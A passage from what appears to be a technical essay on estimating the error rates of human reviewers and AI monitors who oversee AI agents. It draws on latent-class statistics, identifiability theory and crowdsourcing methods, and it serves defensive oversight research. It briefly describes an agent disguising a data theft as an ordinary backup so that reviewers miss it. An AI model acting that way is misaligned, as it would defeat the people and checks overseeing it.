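Bonald and Combes prove that this works when at least three raters have nonzero reliability and the average reliability is positive. If the third rater guesses, the formula divides zero by zero, and the firm knows only the product of the other two raters' reliabilities. Their model also assumes that half the items belong to each class and that each rater is equally accurate on both classes, and neither assumption suits oversight, where harm is rare.

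A longer version of the argument drops both assumptions. Give each rater a score of 1 for every action they flag and 0 for every other action, then subtract that rater's average score. Write π for the prevalence of harm and d for a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is again 0 for someone who guesses. Multiplying two raters' adjusted scores on each action and averaging over all actions gives their covariance, which the model predicts to be

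c₁₂ = π(1 − π) d₁d₂

Doing the same with all three raters gives

c₁₂₃ = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d₁d₂d₃

Suppose the AI monitor joins the reviewer and the colleague, flagging every action above some probability of harm, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The firm would observe covariances of 0.0347 (reviewer and colleague), 0.0371 (reviewer and monitor) and 0.0473 (colleague and monitor), and a three-way average of 0.0208. It can then work backwards:

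1. Dividing the three-way average by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels every d and leaves (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)). The result is 2.67, which only π = 0.10 can produce.
2. Multiplying the reviewer's two covariances and dividing by the third gives π(1 − π)d₁² = 0.0272, so d₁ = 0.55.
3. The reviewer flags 10.5% of actions, and this share equals the false-alarm rate plus πd₁. The false-alarm rate is therefore 0.105 − 0.055 = 0.05, and the sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.60.

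The firm has recovered the reviewer's matrix without checking any actions. But the calculation used all seven frequencies, so none remain to test whether the raters err independently. The seven numbers would fit almost as well if the raters' errors were not independent. A fourth rater would leave six frequencies for that test.

### More than two classes

With three raters and four classes (safe, destroys data, exposes a secret, exceeds permission), there are 63 frequencies and 39 unknowns, but having more frequencies than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues describe an example from the statistician Leo Goodman, in which four raters give yes-or-no answers about items of three hidden classes. The model has 14 unknowns and 15 frequencies, but the frequencies it can produce vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many sets of error rates fit any frequencies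 it produces.

The fix suggested earlier, splitting harmful actions into blatant and subtle ones, gives three true classes, while reviewers still have only two answers. If four reviewers judged every action, the firm would have exactly the case in Goodman's example.

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal found a condition that does guarantee uniqueness for three raters. It depends on how well each rater's confusion matrix separates the classes. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that, in every set of I rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. Kruskal's theorem, as Allman and colleagues apply it to hidden classes, is that if every class has a positive prevalence and the ranks satisfy

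I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2

for K classes, then only one set of prevalences and confusion matrices fits, apart from the names of the classes.

For two classes, the ranks must add up to 6. A matrix has rank 2 if its two rows differ and rank 1 if they are the same, so three informative raters meet the condition. If one of the three is a developer who approves everything, that developer's matrix has identical rows and the total falls to 5. Four classes require a total of 10. Two raters who distinguish all four classes contribute 4 each, so the third needs only a rank of 2. A reviewer who answers just "safe" or "harmful" can be the third rater if each of the four classes has a different chance of getting a "harmful" answer. Kruskal also observed that two raters alone never give a unique solution, even if they have more labels to choose from.

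Allman and colleagues turned the condition into one that a firm can check before collecting any data. If rater j can give κⱼ different answers, the solution is unique for almost all parameter values when

min(K, κ₁) + min(K, κ₂) + min(K, κ₃) ≥ 2K + 2

To handle more than three raters, they sort them into three groups and treat each group's combined answers as one rater's answer. With yes-or-no answers and K classes, 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 raters are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This gives three raters for two classes and five for three or four. By this formula, a firm that wanted to separate blatant harm, subtle harm and no harm using marks alone would need five people to judge the same action.

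"Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so error rates drawn at random would have no chance of hitting one. But people don't draw their habits at random, and approving everything is both a common habit and an exception. Allman and colleagues' conclusion that identifiability problems are unlikely in practice is therefore too optimistic for oversight. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models*, point out a similar problem: a restriction can confine a model entirely to the exceptional set, so "almost all" results don't carry over. They studied educational tests, but the warning applies equally to a model that gives each overseer a single accuracy. Such a model needs its own proof, which Bonald and Combes supplied for theirs.

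### Which class is which

Even when the solution is unique in Kruskal's sense, you can't tell from the marks which class is the harmful one. Suppose 90% of actions are harmful, the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.40, and the colleague has 0.10 and 0.20. These raters would produce the same marks as the original pair, because the only change is that the names "harmful" and "safe" are swapped. Allman and colleagues call this label swapping. With K classes there are K! ways to assign the names, or 24 for the four classes above, and all fit equally well.

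The firm therefore has to assume something about its raters. Hui and Walter assume that the established test's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which makes it better than guessing, and they consider this reasonable for any test of practical value. Assuming this about one rater is enough, because the covariances then show whether each of the others tends to agree with that rater or contradict them. Bonald and Combes assume only that the raters are better than guessing on average, so some can be wrong more often than right.

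The assumption that most reviewers do better than guessing is safe when their mistakes are careless, but less safe when an agent disguises a harmful action. If the agent hides a theft of data inside an ordinary-looking backup, reviewers might flag it less often than a clumsy but harmless command. If most reviewers were misled in this way and the firm kept the assumption, it would mistake the harmful class for the harmless one. The firm could notice the error because the estimated prevalence would also flip. If it expects one action in ten to be harmful, it should be suspicious of an estimate of nine in ten. But if disguised acts were rare among many obvious ones, the estimate would not flip, because the average reviewer would still look competent.

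### Doing without a third rater

A firm with one reviewer and an AI monitor has only two raters. Hui and Walter showed that two are enough if they judge two groups of items with different prevalences and make errors at the same rates in both. Each group yields three frequencies, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each rater and one prevalence for each group.

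Suppose the reviewer and the colleague also judge a second group of actions, taken by a newer agent, and 40% of these actions are harmful. If the colleague never erred, the reviewer's sensitivity would have to be 0.31 in the original group and 0.51 in the new one. That contradicts the assumption of constant error rates, so the firm can rule out a perfect colleague. Only the original values and their mirror image fit both groups.

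Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data on 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, well within the margins of error. This is encouraging, but the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium research, and the comparison didn't check false alarms. The two skin tests are also much more alike than an X-ray and a blood test, which Hui and Walter gave as their example of tests with unrelated errors.

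*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the groups differ in prevalence, the tests perform equally well in each group, and the tests err independently given the truth. In oversight, the first two are hard to satisfy together, because a group with a higher share of harmful actions probably also has a different mix of blatant and subtle harm, which changes the overseer's sensitivity. Lewis and Torgerson likewise stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population. They also warn that the method can perform very poorly when the prevalences are close together, so a firm can't keep the difficulty constant by choosing two nearly identical groups.

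With R raters and S groups, Hui and Walter count (2^R − 1)S frequencies and 2R + S unknowns. A reviewer working alone supplies S frequencies for S + 2 unknowns, which is two too few no matter how many groups the firm defines.

An item's group can serve as a third rater because it gives information about the true label and doesn't depend on either rater's mistakes. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, applies this idea to speeches about immigration in the US Congress. Two people code each speech's tone, and the speaker's party is the third source. He assumes that each coder is right more than half the time on every class, and that the true tone is the only feature of the speech that affects their errors. Vague coding rules violate the second assumption because coders fill the gaps with their own rules. He therefore suggests that researchers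 carefully label about 100 texts themselves and use them to test the assumptions.

Ouyang and Xu (2021), in *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates*, extend the theory from separate groups to any measured feature that shifts the prevalence, and give conditions under which the solution is unique. The feature can also change how raters answer, as long as it shifts the log-odds of an answer, log(p / (1 − p)), equally for every true class. An overseer's fatigue could fit this if it raised the log-odds of a "safe" mark by the same amount for harmful and safe actions.

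Gold items, whose true labels the firm knows, are a more direct remedy. If they show that the reviewer's sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.95, three of the five unknowns remain, and the three frequencies from the reviewer and the colleague determine them. The reviewer's 10.5% flagging rate implies a prevalence of (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.10. The covariance of 0.0347 then implies that the colleague's d, sensitivity minus false-alarm rate, is 0.0347 / (0.09 × 0.55) = 0.70. Since the colleague flags 17% of items, the false-alarm rate is 0.17 − 0.07 = 0.10 and the sensitivity is 0.80.

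The same method could spare reviewers a lot of work. The firm could run its AI monitor on thousands of gold items and then infer the reviewer's matrix from ordinary actions that both had judged. This would again depend on the two making independent errors, whereas measuring the reviewer directly would not. The inference would also need gold items of both classes. Anthropic's experiment planted only dangerous commands, and knowing just one rater's sensitivity leaves four unknowns with only three observed frequencies to solve for them. A monitor with calibrated probabilities can also supply missing information, because it gives the chance that each action is harmful.

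Finally, the firm can combine the labels with a prior distribution stating in advance which error rates it thinks plausible. Lewis and Torgerson note that a prior can make even a single test usable, although it provides one frequency for three unknowns. They insist that researchers justify their priors, because the choice can strongly influence the results. When the error rates aren't identifiable, that influence remains however many labels the firm collects. In the 74% example, the labels fix only the product of the two reliabilities, at 0.48. Someone confident that the AI is right 95% to 99% of the time will conclude that the human is right 74.5% to 76.7% of the time. Someone equally confident in the human will reach the same figures for the AI from the same labels.

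### Two AI classifiers and 400 human labels

These remedies are easy to overlook in applied work. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* fitted a Dawid–Skene model to labels from two language models, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super. The language models sorted 35,278 code comments by the kind of task AI had helped with, using six categories and a seventh, "false positive", for comments that only seemed to report AI use. Two raters and seven classes give 48 frequencies from which to estimate 90 unknowns. The language models also sorted the comments by the form of help the AI gave, using five classes, which gives 24 frequencies for 44 unknowns. Neither set of labels was enough to determine the language models' error rates.

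The missing information came from 500 comments that two annotators had labelled by hand. The researchers used 400 of them to set the starting values for the prevalences and both confusion matrices. The EM algorithm improves the fit step by step from these values, so when a range of solutions fits equally well, its answer depends on where it starts. The researchers also chose priors that gave more weight to correct answers than to mistakes. These priors determine which class is which and favour some of the equally well-fitting solutions over others.

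The two models disagreed about the task on 11,781 comments (33%) and about the form of help on 15,139 (43%), and the human labels mattered most in these cases. When the models disagree, the estimated true label depends on which model is more prone to the kind of mistake that would explain the disagreement, and the two models' labels alone aren't enough to determine that.

The researchers compared the final labels with the other 100 hand-labelled comments using Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and handles lopsided classes better than kappa. Agreement was 0.70 for the task and 0.81 for the form of help, compared with 0.76 and 0.66 between the two human annotators. The final labels were therefore about as close to the human ones as a second annotator's might be. It's unclear from this check how much the Dawid–Skene step contributed, since the models could have done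 well without it.

The human labels also apparently left out one class, false positives, because the annotators had removed 173 of them while assembling the 500 comments that supplied the 400 starting labels and 100 test labels. The final model put 7,697 comments, 22% of the total, in that class. That may be about right, since 173 is roughly a quarter of the comments the annotators would have had to look at, but neither model's error rates for the class were based on human labels. Other rows of the error matrices were based on very few. Only 16 of the 500 comments were about documentation, so about 13 starting labels had to be used to estimate how often each model gave each of seven possible answers. The study is good evidence that a few hundred gold labels can guide two AI raters, but it gives no support to the idea that two raters can do without them.

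### What the firm can say without a unique solution

Data from two raters still rule out some possibilities. The reviewer flagged 31% of the actions that the colleague flagged. Those actions include both harmful and safe ones, so if the two err independently and both are better than guessing, the reviewer's sensitivity must be at least 0.31. By the same reasoning, the actions that the colleague passed show that the reviewer's specificity is at least 0.94. The prevalence must lie between 4.5% and 34%. When harm is rare, then, data from two raters tightly limit the reviewer's possible false alarm rate but reveal very little about how much harm the reviewer misses.

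Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive bounds that don't need independence. They start from the fact that two people who are both right must agree, so the rate of agreement is at least the chance that both are right. If one person's being right never makes the other less likely to be right, that chance is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

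average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

where each rater's perfect agreement with themselves counts as a pair. For the human and AI who agree on 74% of items, the bound is √((1 + 1 + 0.74 + 0.74) / 4) = 93.3%. Xu and colleagues prefer to leave out the self-pairs, which gives √0.74 = 86.0%, and they prove that the two versions converge as the number of raters grows. With only two raters, the smaller figure is not a valid bound, because accuracies of 100% and 74% average 87%. A simpler argument does better here. When two raters disagree, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 0.74 + 0.26 / 2 = 87%, whether or not their errors are related.

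Xu and colleagues also bound a model's accuracy from below. They assume that when the human majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to choose the right answer as any particular wrong one. The model's accuracy is then at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority. If that rate exceeds the upper bound for people, the model must be more accurate than the average person.

They tested both assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at each of 100 generated images and picked the most common colour among 20 to 40 objects, and ten did the same for shapes in another 100 images. If one worker was right, another's chance of being right rose from 83.6% to 85.0% for colours and from 54.2% to 58.6% for shapes. When the majority was wrong about a colour, both models they had trained were always right. For shapes, the weaker model was right in 58% of such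 cases and the stronger one in 89%.

Xu and colleagues then used the method to certify some models on real tasks. In a test where five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, the version of the bound without self-pairs put the average person's accuracy at 87.9% at most. A language model called SemBERT matched the majority on 91.9% of the 10,000 items, and Xu and colleagues were more than 99.9% confident that it beat the average person. For sentiment on a five-point scale, the bound for people was 66.0% and the best model reached only 59.1%, so they could draw no conclusion.

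The assumption about models is the weak point, and the colour and shape tests were an easy test of it. Those models had learned to detect objects in generated images, so nothing in their training would lead them to repeat human mistakes, whereas training on people's labels can teach a model to repeat them. Suppose the human majority is right on 90% of items, and the model agrees with the majority on 95% of the items the majority gets right and repeats 80% of its mistakes. They would agree on 93.5% of items, but the model would be right on only 87.5%, so the supposed lower bound on its accuracy would be 6 points too high. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels wherever possible to check the assumptions.

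A bound on average accuracy is also not very informative when harm is rare. The two identical reviewers in the earlier kappa example agree on 86.65% of actions, which limits their average accuracy to 93.3%. A developer who approves everything would be 90% accurate, which is within that limit.

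## How many labels are needed, and who must judge the same items

Premise 3 is that oversight yields enough labels to estimate an overseer's confusion matrix. In practice, reviewers divide the work, and many actions get only one label. Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) say in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, a study with data from Meta, that most practical labelling tasks collect at most three labels per item. Whether such sparse labels are enough depends on which raters judge the same actions and how many actions they have in common.

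### Which raters have to overlap

We can draw each rater as a point and join two points with a line if the two raters have judged some of the same actions. We assume for now that half the actions are harmful and that each rater has a single accuracy. As before, each line then gives one number, the product of the two raters' reliabilities.

If one rater has an unknown reliability x, these products make the reliabilities along any path of lines from that rater alternate between a known number divided by x and a known number times x. If the path returns to the first rater after an odd number of steps, x equals a known number divided by x, which fixes x². After an even number of steps, the path gives only x = x, which is true of any value. To determine every reliability, the firm therefore needs a loop with an odd number of raters, such as a triangle, and a path from every other rater to that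 loop.

Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, showed that these conditions are necessary and sufficient in this model. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (2019) extends the result to raters who fall into unconnected groups, each of which needs its own odd loop. In that case, the firm must also assume that each group's raters do better than guessing on average.

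A common arrangement in oversight fails this test. Suppose an AI monitor marks every action and each of three human reviewers works alone on a separate batch. The lines form a star with the monitor at the centre and no loops. If the monitor's reliability is 0.6 and the reviewers' are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.24. A monitor with 0.8 and reviewers with 0.6, 0.375 and 0.3 would give the same products, however many actions they judged. If the first two reviewers also shared a batch, their product of 0.40 would complete a triangle and determine the monitor's reliability, because 0.48 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.36, the square of 0.6.

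Few pairs of raters need to overlap. Ten raters form 45 pairs, but ten pairs are enough if they connect everyone and include an odd loop. But a rater who guesses can't serve as a link, because every product with that rater is 0. Long loops are also more sensitive to noise, since each step adds another product's error. Ma and colleagues relate robustness to noise to a matrix called the signless Laplacian, which has each rater's number of partners on its diagonal and a 1 for each overlapping pair. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0 for a connected graph without an odd loop, 0.38 for a ring of five raters and 1 for a triangle.

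### How noise affects the three-rater estimate

In the earlier example, the human, the AI and the third rater have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The firm estimates the product c of two raters' reliabilities by scoring each item they both judged +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, then averaging the scores over n items. The standard error of this average is √((1 − c²) / n). The smallest product is 0.24, for the AI and the third rater, and its standard error is 0.14 with 50 shared items and 0.03 with 1,000.

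The formula for the human's reliability divides by this product, so an error in it has a large effect. Suppose the other two products are exactly right and, with 50 items, this one is estimated a standard error too low, at 0.10. The human's reliability then comes out at 1.2, above the maximum possible value of 1. If the estimate is a standard error too high, at 0.38, the human's accuracy comes out at 82% instead of 90%. With 1,000 items, estimates one standard error too low and too high give accuracies of 93% and 88%.

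All three products vary in practice. If the three raters judge the same items, the estimate of the human's accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 50 items and 2.5 points with 1,000. A firm could get the same 2.5-point standard error by checking the human on about 145 gold items, whereas the three-rater method uses 3,000 labels.

Bonald and Combes worked out how the requirement grows when answers are sparse. Let each rater answer each item with probability q, and let ε be the largest error the firm will accept in anyone's reliability. For each rater, find the most reliable pair among the others and take the geometric mean of their reliabilities; let a be the lowest of these figures. In the worst case, any method needs a number of items proportional to

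1 / (q² a⁴ ε²)

apart from a factor that matters only when a is close to 1. Their own algorithm, which applies the three-rater formula with the most informative pair for each rater, needs no more than this except for a constant and a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of raters. The q² appears because two raters both answer only a share q² of the items. Halving q therefore quadruples the items and doubles the total number of marks, while halving a multiplies the items by 16.

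The number of items needed to find out which raters do better than guessing and which do worse is proportional to n / (q² a² b²), where n is the number of raters and b is the sum of their reliabilities. This requirement is hard to meet when the reliabilities of good and adversarial raters nearly cancel out. The constants in both results are loose, so the results show how the required number of items grows, but not the number itself.

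Bonald and Combes simulated 50 raters and 10,000 items, with each rater labeling about a quarter of the items. One rater was always right, two had a reliability of 0.55, and the other 47 guessed. With about 125,000 labels in total, their algorithm's largest error in estimating any rater's reliability averaged 0.05.

### Counting pairs or counting triples

The earlier calculation that allowed for rare harm and separate error rates needed a three-way average, which uses only actions that all three raters have judged. If each rater judges a random fifth of 10,000 actions, any two raters have about 400 actions in common, and all three have about 80. With these samples, the covariance between the reviewer and the colleague would have a standard error of 25% of its value, compared with 66% for the three-way average of the reviewer, the colleague and the monitor. If all three judged the same 1,000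 actions, the standard errors would be 16% and 19%, so the three-way average is less precise mostly because so few actions are judged by all three.

The gap between pairs and triples widens with more classes. With four classes, the table of possible label combinations has 16 cells for a pair of raters and 64 for a triple. In their 2019 paper on pairwise counts, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that reaching an error of ε with failure probability δ takes on the order of log(1/δ) / ε² shared items for pairs and K log(K/δ) / ε² for triples, where K is the number of classes.

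Labels from pairs of raters, however, don't determine the prevalence of harmful actions. With unlimited data on every pair, the firm knows how often each of the three raters flags an action and how each pair covaries. Any prevalence from 7.8% to 29% fits those numbers, and the reviewer's implied sensitivity falls from 0.67 to 0.36 across that range. A prevalence of 7.8% would mean that the monitor never misses a harmful action, and 29% would mean that the reviewer never flags a safe one. The data would fit only one prevalence if some rater really never missed a harmful action and some rater never flagged a safe one, but not otherwise.

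### A method that needs only pairs

Ibrahim and colleagues turn this observation into a method. Write Θⱼ for rater j's confusion matrix, with one row per true class, and D for a matrix with the prevalences on its diagonal. If R₁₂(y, y′) is the share of items that rater 1 calls y and rater 2 calls y′, conditional independence implies

R₁₂ = Θ₁ᵀ D Θ₂

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Each column of R₁₂ covers the items to which rater 2 gave one particular answer. Dividing the column by its total gives the distribution of rater 1's answers on those items, and this distribution is a weighted average of the rows of Θ₁. The weights are the chances of each true class, given rater 2's answer.

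Suppose rater 2 says "exposes a secret" only when an action does expose one. All the weight then falls on one true class, so the column equals that class's row of rater 1's matrix. If every class has such a specialist among rater 1's partners, every row of Θ₁ appears among the columns. The remaining problem is to find those columns without knowing who the specialists are.

The algorithm, called MultiSPA, repeats the following steps for each rater:

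1. Collect the columns from all the rater's partners and scale each to sum to 1.
2. Pick the longest column, treating it as an arrow. An average of several arrows is never longer than the longest of them, so this one must be a row of the matrix.
3. Remove the direction of that arrow from all the columns and pick the longest of what remains. Repeat until there is one column per class.

The rows come out in an arbitrary order for each rater, so MultiSPA matches the orders between raters who share items. It then computes the prevalences from the pair tables and the estimated matrices.

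Real specialists make mistakes, so the theorem behind MultiSPA asks only that, for each class k, some partner satisfies

P(answers k | truth is k) ≥ (1 − ε) × Σⱼ P(answers k | truth is j)

where ε is 0 for a perfect specialist. The error in the estimated matrix is then at most of the order of

√K κ² × max(σε, √ln(1/δ) / (η√S))

S is the number of items each pair shares, and η is the frequency of the rarest answer. The condition number κ is large when two rows of the rater's matrix are nearly alike, and σ is the matrix's largest singular value, a measure of its size. More shared items reduce only the right-hand term, and the left-hand term remains as long as the specialists are imperfect. The right-hand term grows when one answer is rare, as "harmful" usually is.

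The earlier example shows how imperfect specialists distort MultiSPA's estimates. Even with unlimited data, it would estimate the reviewer's sensitivity as 0.31 and specificity as 0.94, while the true values are 0.60 and 0.95. MultiSPA uses the actions that the colleague flagged as its sample of harmful actions. The colleague flags only 10% of safe actions, but safe actions are nine times as common as harmful ones, so more than half of the colleague's flags are false. The firm would get the same estimates by treating the colleague as infallible.

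Ibrahim and colleagues also propose a slower method, MultiSPA-KL, which starts from these estimates and adjusts all the matrices together until they fit the pair tables. With three or more classes, its guarantee places a weaker condition on the specialists, but requires specialists in two separate groups of raters. With two classes the condition is as strict as before, so the better-fitting estimate in the example could still be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.67.

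The simulated data used to test both versions had 10,000 items, three equally common classes and 25 raters. One rater was usually right and the others had random confusion matrices. The table converts the reported average errors into a typical error for a single matrix entry.

| Method | Each rater answers 20% of items | Each rater answers all items |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSPA | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| MultiSPA-KL | 0.03 | 0.01 |
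| TensorADMM, which uses triples | 0.03 | 0.01 |

MultiSPA-KL and the method based on triples were almost equally accurate, so the simulation gives little support to the claim that pairs are better for recovering matrices. It does support the broader point that about five labels per item can be enough when pairs of raters share about 400 items, which is far more than two reviewers in a firm are likely to share by chance.

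### Raters who never met

In crowdsourcing, two workers typically never judge the same item. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, found that 90.68% of worker pairs had no items in common in RTE, a well-known set of text judgements by 164 workers, and 96.57% had none in TREC, a set of relevance judgements by 762 workers.

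Their remedy is to work out the missing tables from existing ones. Suppose raters m and n share no items, but m overlaps with r, n overlaps with s, and r and s overlap with each other. Then

R(m, n) = R(m, r) × R(s, r)⁻¹ × R(s, n)

When each rater has a single reliability, products of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.24 for three pairs of raters give 0.48 × 0.20 / 0.24 = 0.40 for the pair that judged no items in common. If m and n are the same rater, the calculation becomes the three-rater formula. Once the table of pairs is complete, the method needs only one set of class specialists among all the raters, instead of two separate groups.

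A firm that controls who judges what can choose r and s and have them judge some of everyone's items. Ibrahim and Fu call them designated annotators. AI monitors could easily take this role, since they can mark every action. A single monitor produces the star pattern that failed earlier, but two monitors form a triangle with each reviewer, even if no two humans judge the same action. The firm would then be relying on the two AI models to make independent mistakes.

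The calculation also inverts a table, which amplifies noise when the table is nearly uninformative. Ibrahim and Fu's error bound grows with 1 / ρ², where ρ is the smallest singular value among the tables and is 0 when one rater's answers are independent of another's. For the reviewer and the colleague, ρ falls from 0.044 when 10% of actions are harmful to 0.0045 when 1% are, which makes the bound about a hundred times looser.

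When the firm can't choose which people judge the same items, one version of the method fits all the observed tables at once and gives less weight to tables that fit badly, which are often those based on few shared items. On the RTE data, this version mislabelled 7.25% of items, compared with 10.31% for majority voting, which uses no model. The direct calculation mislabelled 13.87%, and skipping the missing tables altogether gave 48.75%, so handling missing pairs carelessly can be much worse than using no model.

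### Recovering labels and recovering a matrix

All of those figures are errors in labels, the measure used in most theory and nearly all tests on real data. To correct for its overseer, an AI system needs the matrix, and estimating the matrix requires different data from estimating the labels.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) bounds the errors in both the labels and the raters' estimated accuracies. It assumes that n raters all judge the same m items and that each rater has a single accuracy. The bound on the share of wrong labels shrinks exponentially with n, so doubling the number of raters squares it. The largest error in any rater's estimated accuracy is at most 2√(ln m / m), which is 0.17 for 1,000 items and 0.06 for 10,000. This second bound depends on the number of items rather than the number of raters,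 so having each rater judge more items improves the estimated error matrix.

Gao and Zhou also show that, in the limit, the uncertainty about a rater's accuracy is as small as if the true labels were known. This is plausible when each item has so many raters that their combined answer is almost always right. But their conditions allow only 7 to 12 raters for 1,000 items, and all must judge every item. With three raters, as calculated above, the true labels remain uncertain and the marks are far less informative than gold items.

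A method can also estimate how raters err accurately while getting many labels wrong. In Bonald and Combes's simulation with three informative raters, 28.4% of the final labels were wrong, the same share as for a method given every rater's reliability in advance. MultiSPA-KL got 31.7% of labels wrong in the test where its matrix entries were typically off by 0.03. This is useful for oversight because a firm can learn how a reviewer errs without being able to tell which of the reviewer's marks were errors.

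Accurate labels are also weak evidence of an accurate matrix. On real data, Bonald and Combes could report only label errors because they had no information about the workers' true reliability. They dropped every worker with fewer than 10 labels, because otherwise none of the methods consistently matched majority voting. Even then, only two of the six datasets showed a clear gain over majority voting. On RTE, majority voting was wrong on 10% of items and their method on 38%, although each remaining worker had judged 49 items on average. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced the error on the same data to 7.12%, but they too reported only label errors for human workers.

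### When harm is rare

Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and a firm reviews 1,000 actions. The estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity then rests on about 10 harmful cases. If the reviewer catches 7, the estimate is 0.7 with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.14. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, so the reviewer might miss anywhere from 7% to 65% of harmful actions. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 harmful cases, or about 8,400 reviewed actions. This calculation assumes that the firm knows which actions were harmful.

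Specificity is easier to measure because 990 of the 1,000 actions are safe. For a specificity of 0.95, the standard error is 0.007. Even this small error matters when the firm estimates the prevalence of harmful actions. A reviewer with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.95 flags 5.65% of the actions. The correction formula then gives a prevalence of 2.1% if the firm estimates the false-alarm rate at 4.3%, and slightly less than zero if it estimates the rate at 5.7%.

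Estimation is even harder without true labels. For the original reviewer and colleague, the covariance π(1 − π)d₁d₂ falls from 0.0347 to 0.0038 as prevalence falls from 10% to 1%. At 1% prevalence, its standard error from 1,000 shared actions is 0.0028, so the firm could barely distinguish the two raters' agreement from chance. Any estimate that divides by this covariance would be unusable.

Rare kinds of item can also cause errors in the Dawid–Skene model, however much data there is. Gao and Zhou describe a case in which half the raters are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. Only about √m of the m items are rare. The model gives most of the weight to the raters who are good at the common items, and uses the same weights on the rare ones. With a probability of at least 0.3, its total error is at least an eighth of the number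 of rare items. Majority voting's error shrinks exponentially with the number of raters. In oversight, the rare items could be the harmful ones, and the raters given little weight could be the only people who recognise them.

### When the AI chooses what the human sees

Many firms would save the reviewer's time by having the monitor settle the easy cases and pass on the rest, so the reviewer's labels would come from a selected set of actions. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who catches 90% of blatant harm and 30% of subtle harm, faces 1,000 actions that include 50 cases of each. Of the 900 safe actions, 810 look ordinary and 90 look odd, and the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary-looking ones and 32% of the odd-looking ones. Across all 1,000 actions, the reviewer's sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.95.

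Now let the monitor pass on 10% of the blatant and ordinary actions and 80% of the subtle and odd ones. The reviewer sees 198 actions:

| Kind of action | Passed to the reviewer | Flagged by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blatant | 5 | 4.5 |
| Harmful, subtle | 40 | 12 |
| Safe, ordinary | 81 | 1.6 |
| Safe, odd | 72 | 23 |

On these actions, sensitivity is 0.37 and specificity is 0.84. These figures are right for weighing the reviewer's verdicts on actions that the monitor passes on, but wrong for deciding whether to give the reviewer more of the work, because they make a competent person look almost useless. They would also change whenever the firm updated the monitor.

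A similar distortion arises when engineers use the reviewer's flags to choose which actions to check. If they replay every flagged action but only a tenth of those marked safe, they will find the 60 harmful actions the reviewer caught and about 4 of the 40 the reviewer missed. The raw count gives a sensitivity of 60 / 64, or 94%, although the true sensitivity is 60%.

Recording each action's chance of being selected and dividing by it corrects both biases. Counting each of the 4 missed actions ten times restores the ratio of 60 to 40. In the monitor's case, the calculation is (4.5 / 0.1 + 12 / 0.8) / (5 / 0.1 + 40 / 0.8) = 0.60. The correction works only if every action has some chance of selection, so it fails if the monitor never forwards confident cases. It also adds noise, because a few observations stand in for many. Second opinions need the same correction if the firm requests them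 only for doubtful marks. Meir and colleagues designed their system to request extra labels this way, and they assume that the audited items are a random sample.

### Gold items, planned overlap and oversampling

Firms can collect better data in several ways. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024) lists tests with gold questions among the usual methods for judging workers. The table compares four designs for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.7, when 1% of actions are harmful and the target standard error is 0.05.

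| Design | Actions the reviewer must judge | What else it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | About 8,400 | A replay of each one | Cost |
| Planted harmful actions | 84 | 84 realistic harmful actions | They may not resemble real ones |
| Planned overlap | More than 8,400 | Two other raters on every action | Shared mistakes |
| Oversampling what the monitor flags | About 1,470 | A replay of each one | No data on harm that the monitor misses |

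Planned overlap can't do better than the random audit on this measure, because marks from other raters give at most the information a replay would, but it needs no replays. It works much better for specificity and common kinds of error than for rare harm.

Oversampling flagged actions works because a larger share of them is harmful. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the monitor flags 15.75% of all actions, and 5.7% of those are harmful, compared with 1% overall. But the sample leaves out the tenth of harmful actions that the monitor misses. The reviewer's sensitivity on those could be anything from 0 to 1, which adds an uncertainty of up to 0.1 to the reviewer's overall sensitivity. Adding a few hundred unflagged actions would hardly help, since only about one in 840 is harmful. The firm also can't use the monitor's flags as a second rater's marks within this sample, because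 every action in it is flagged.

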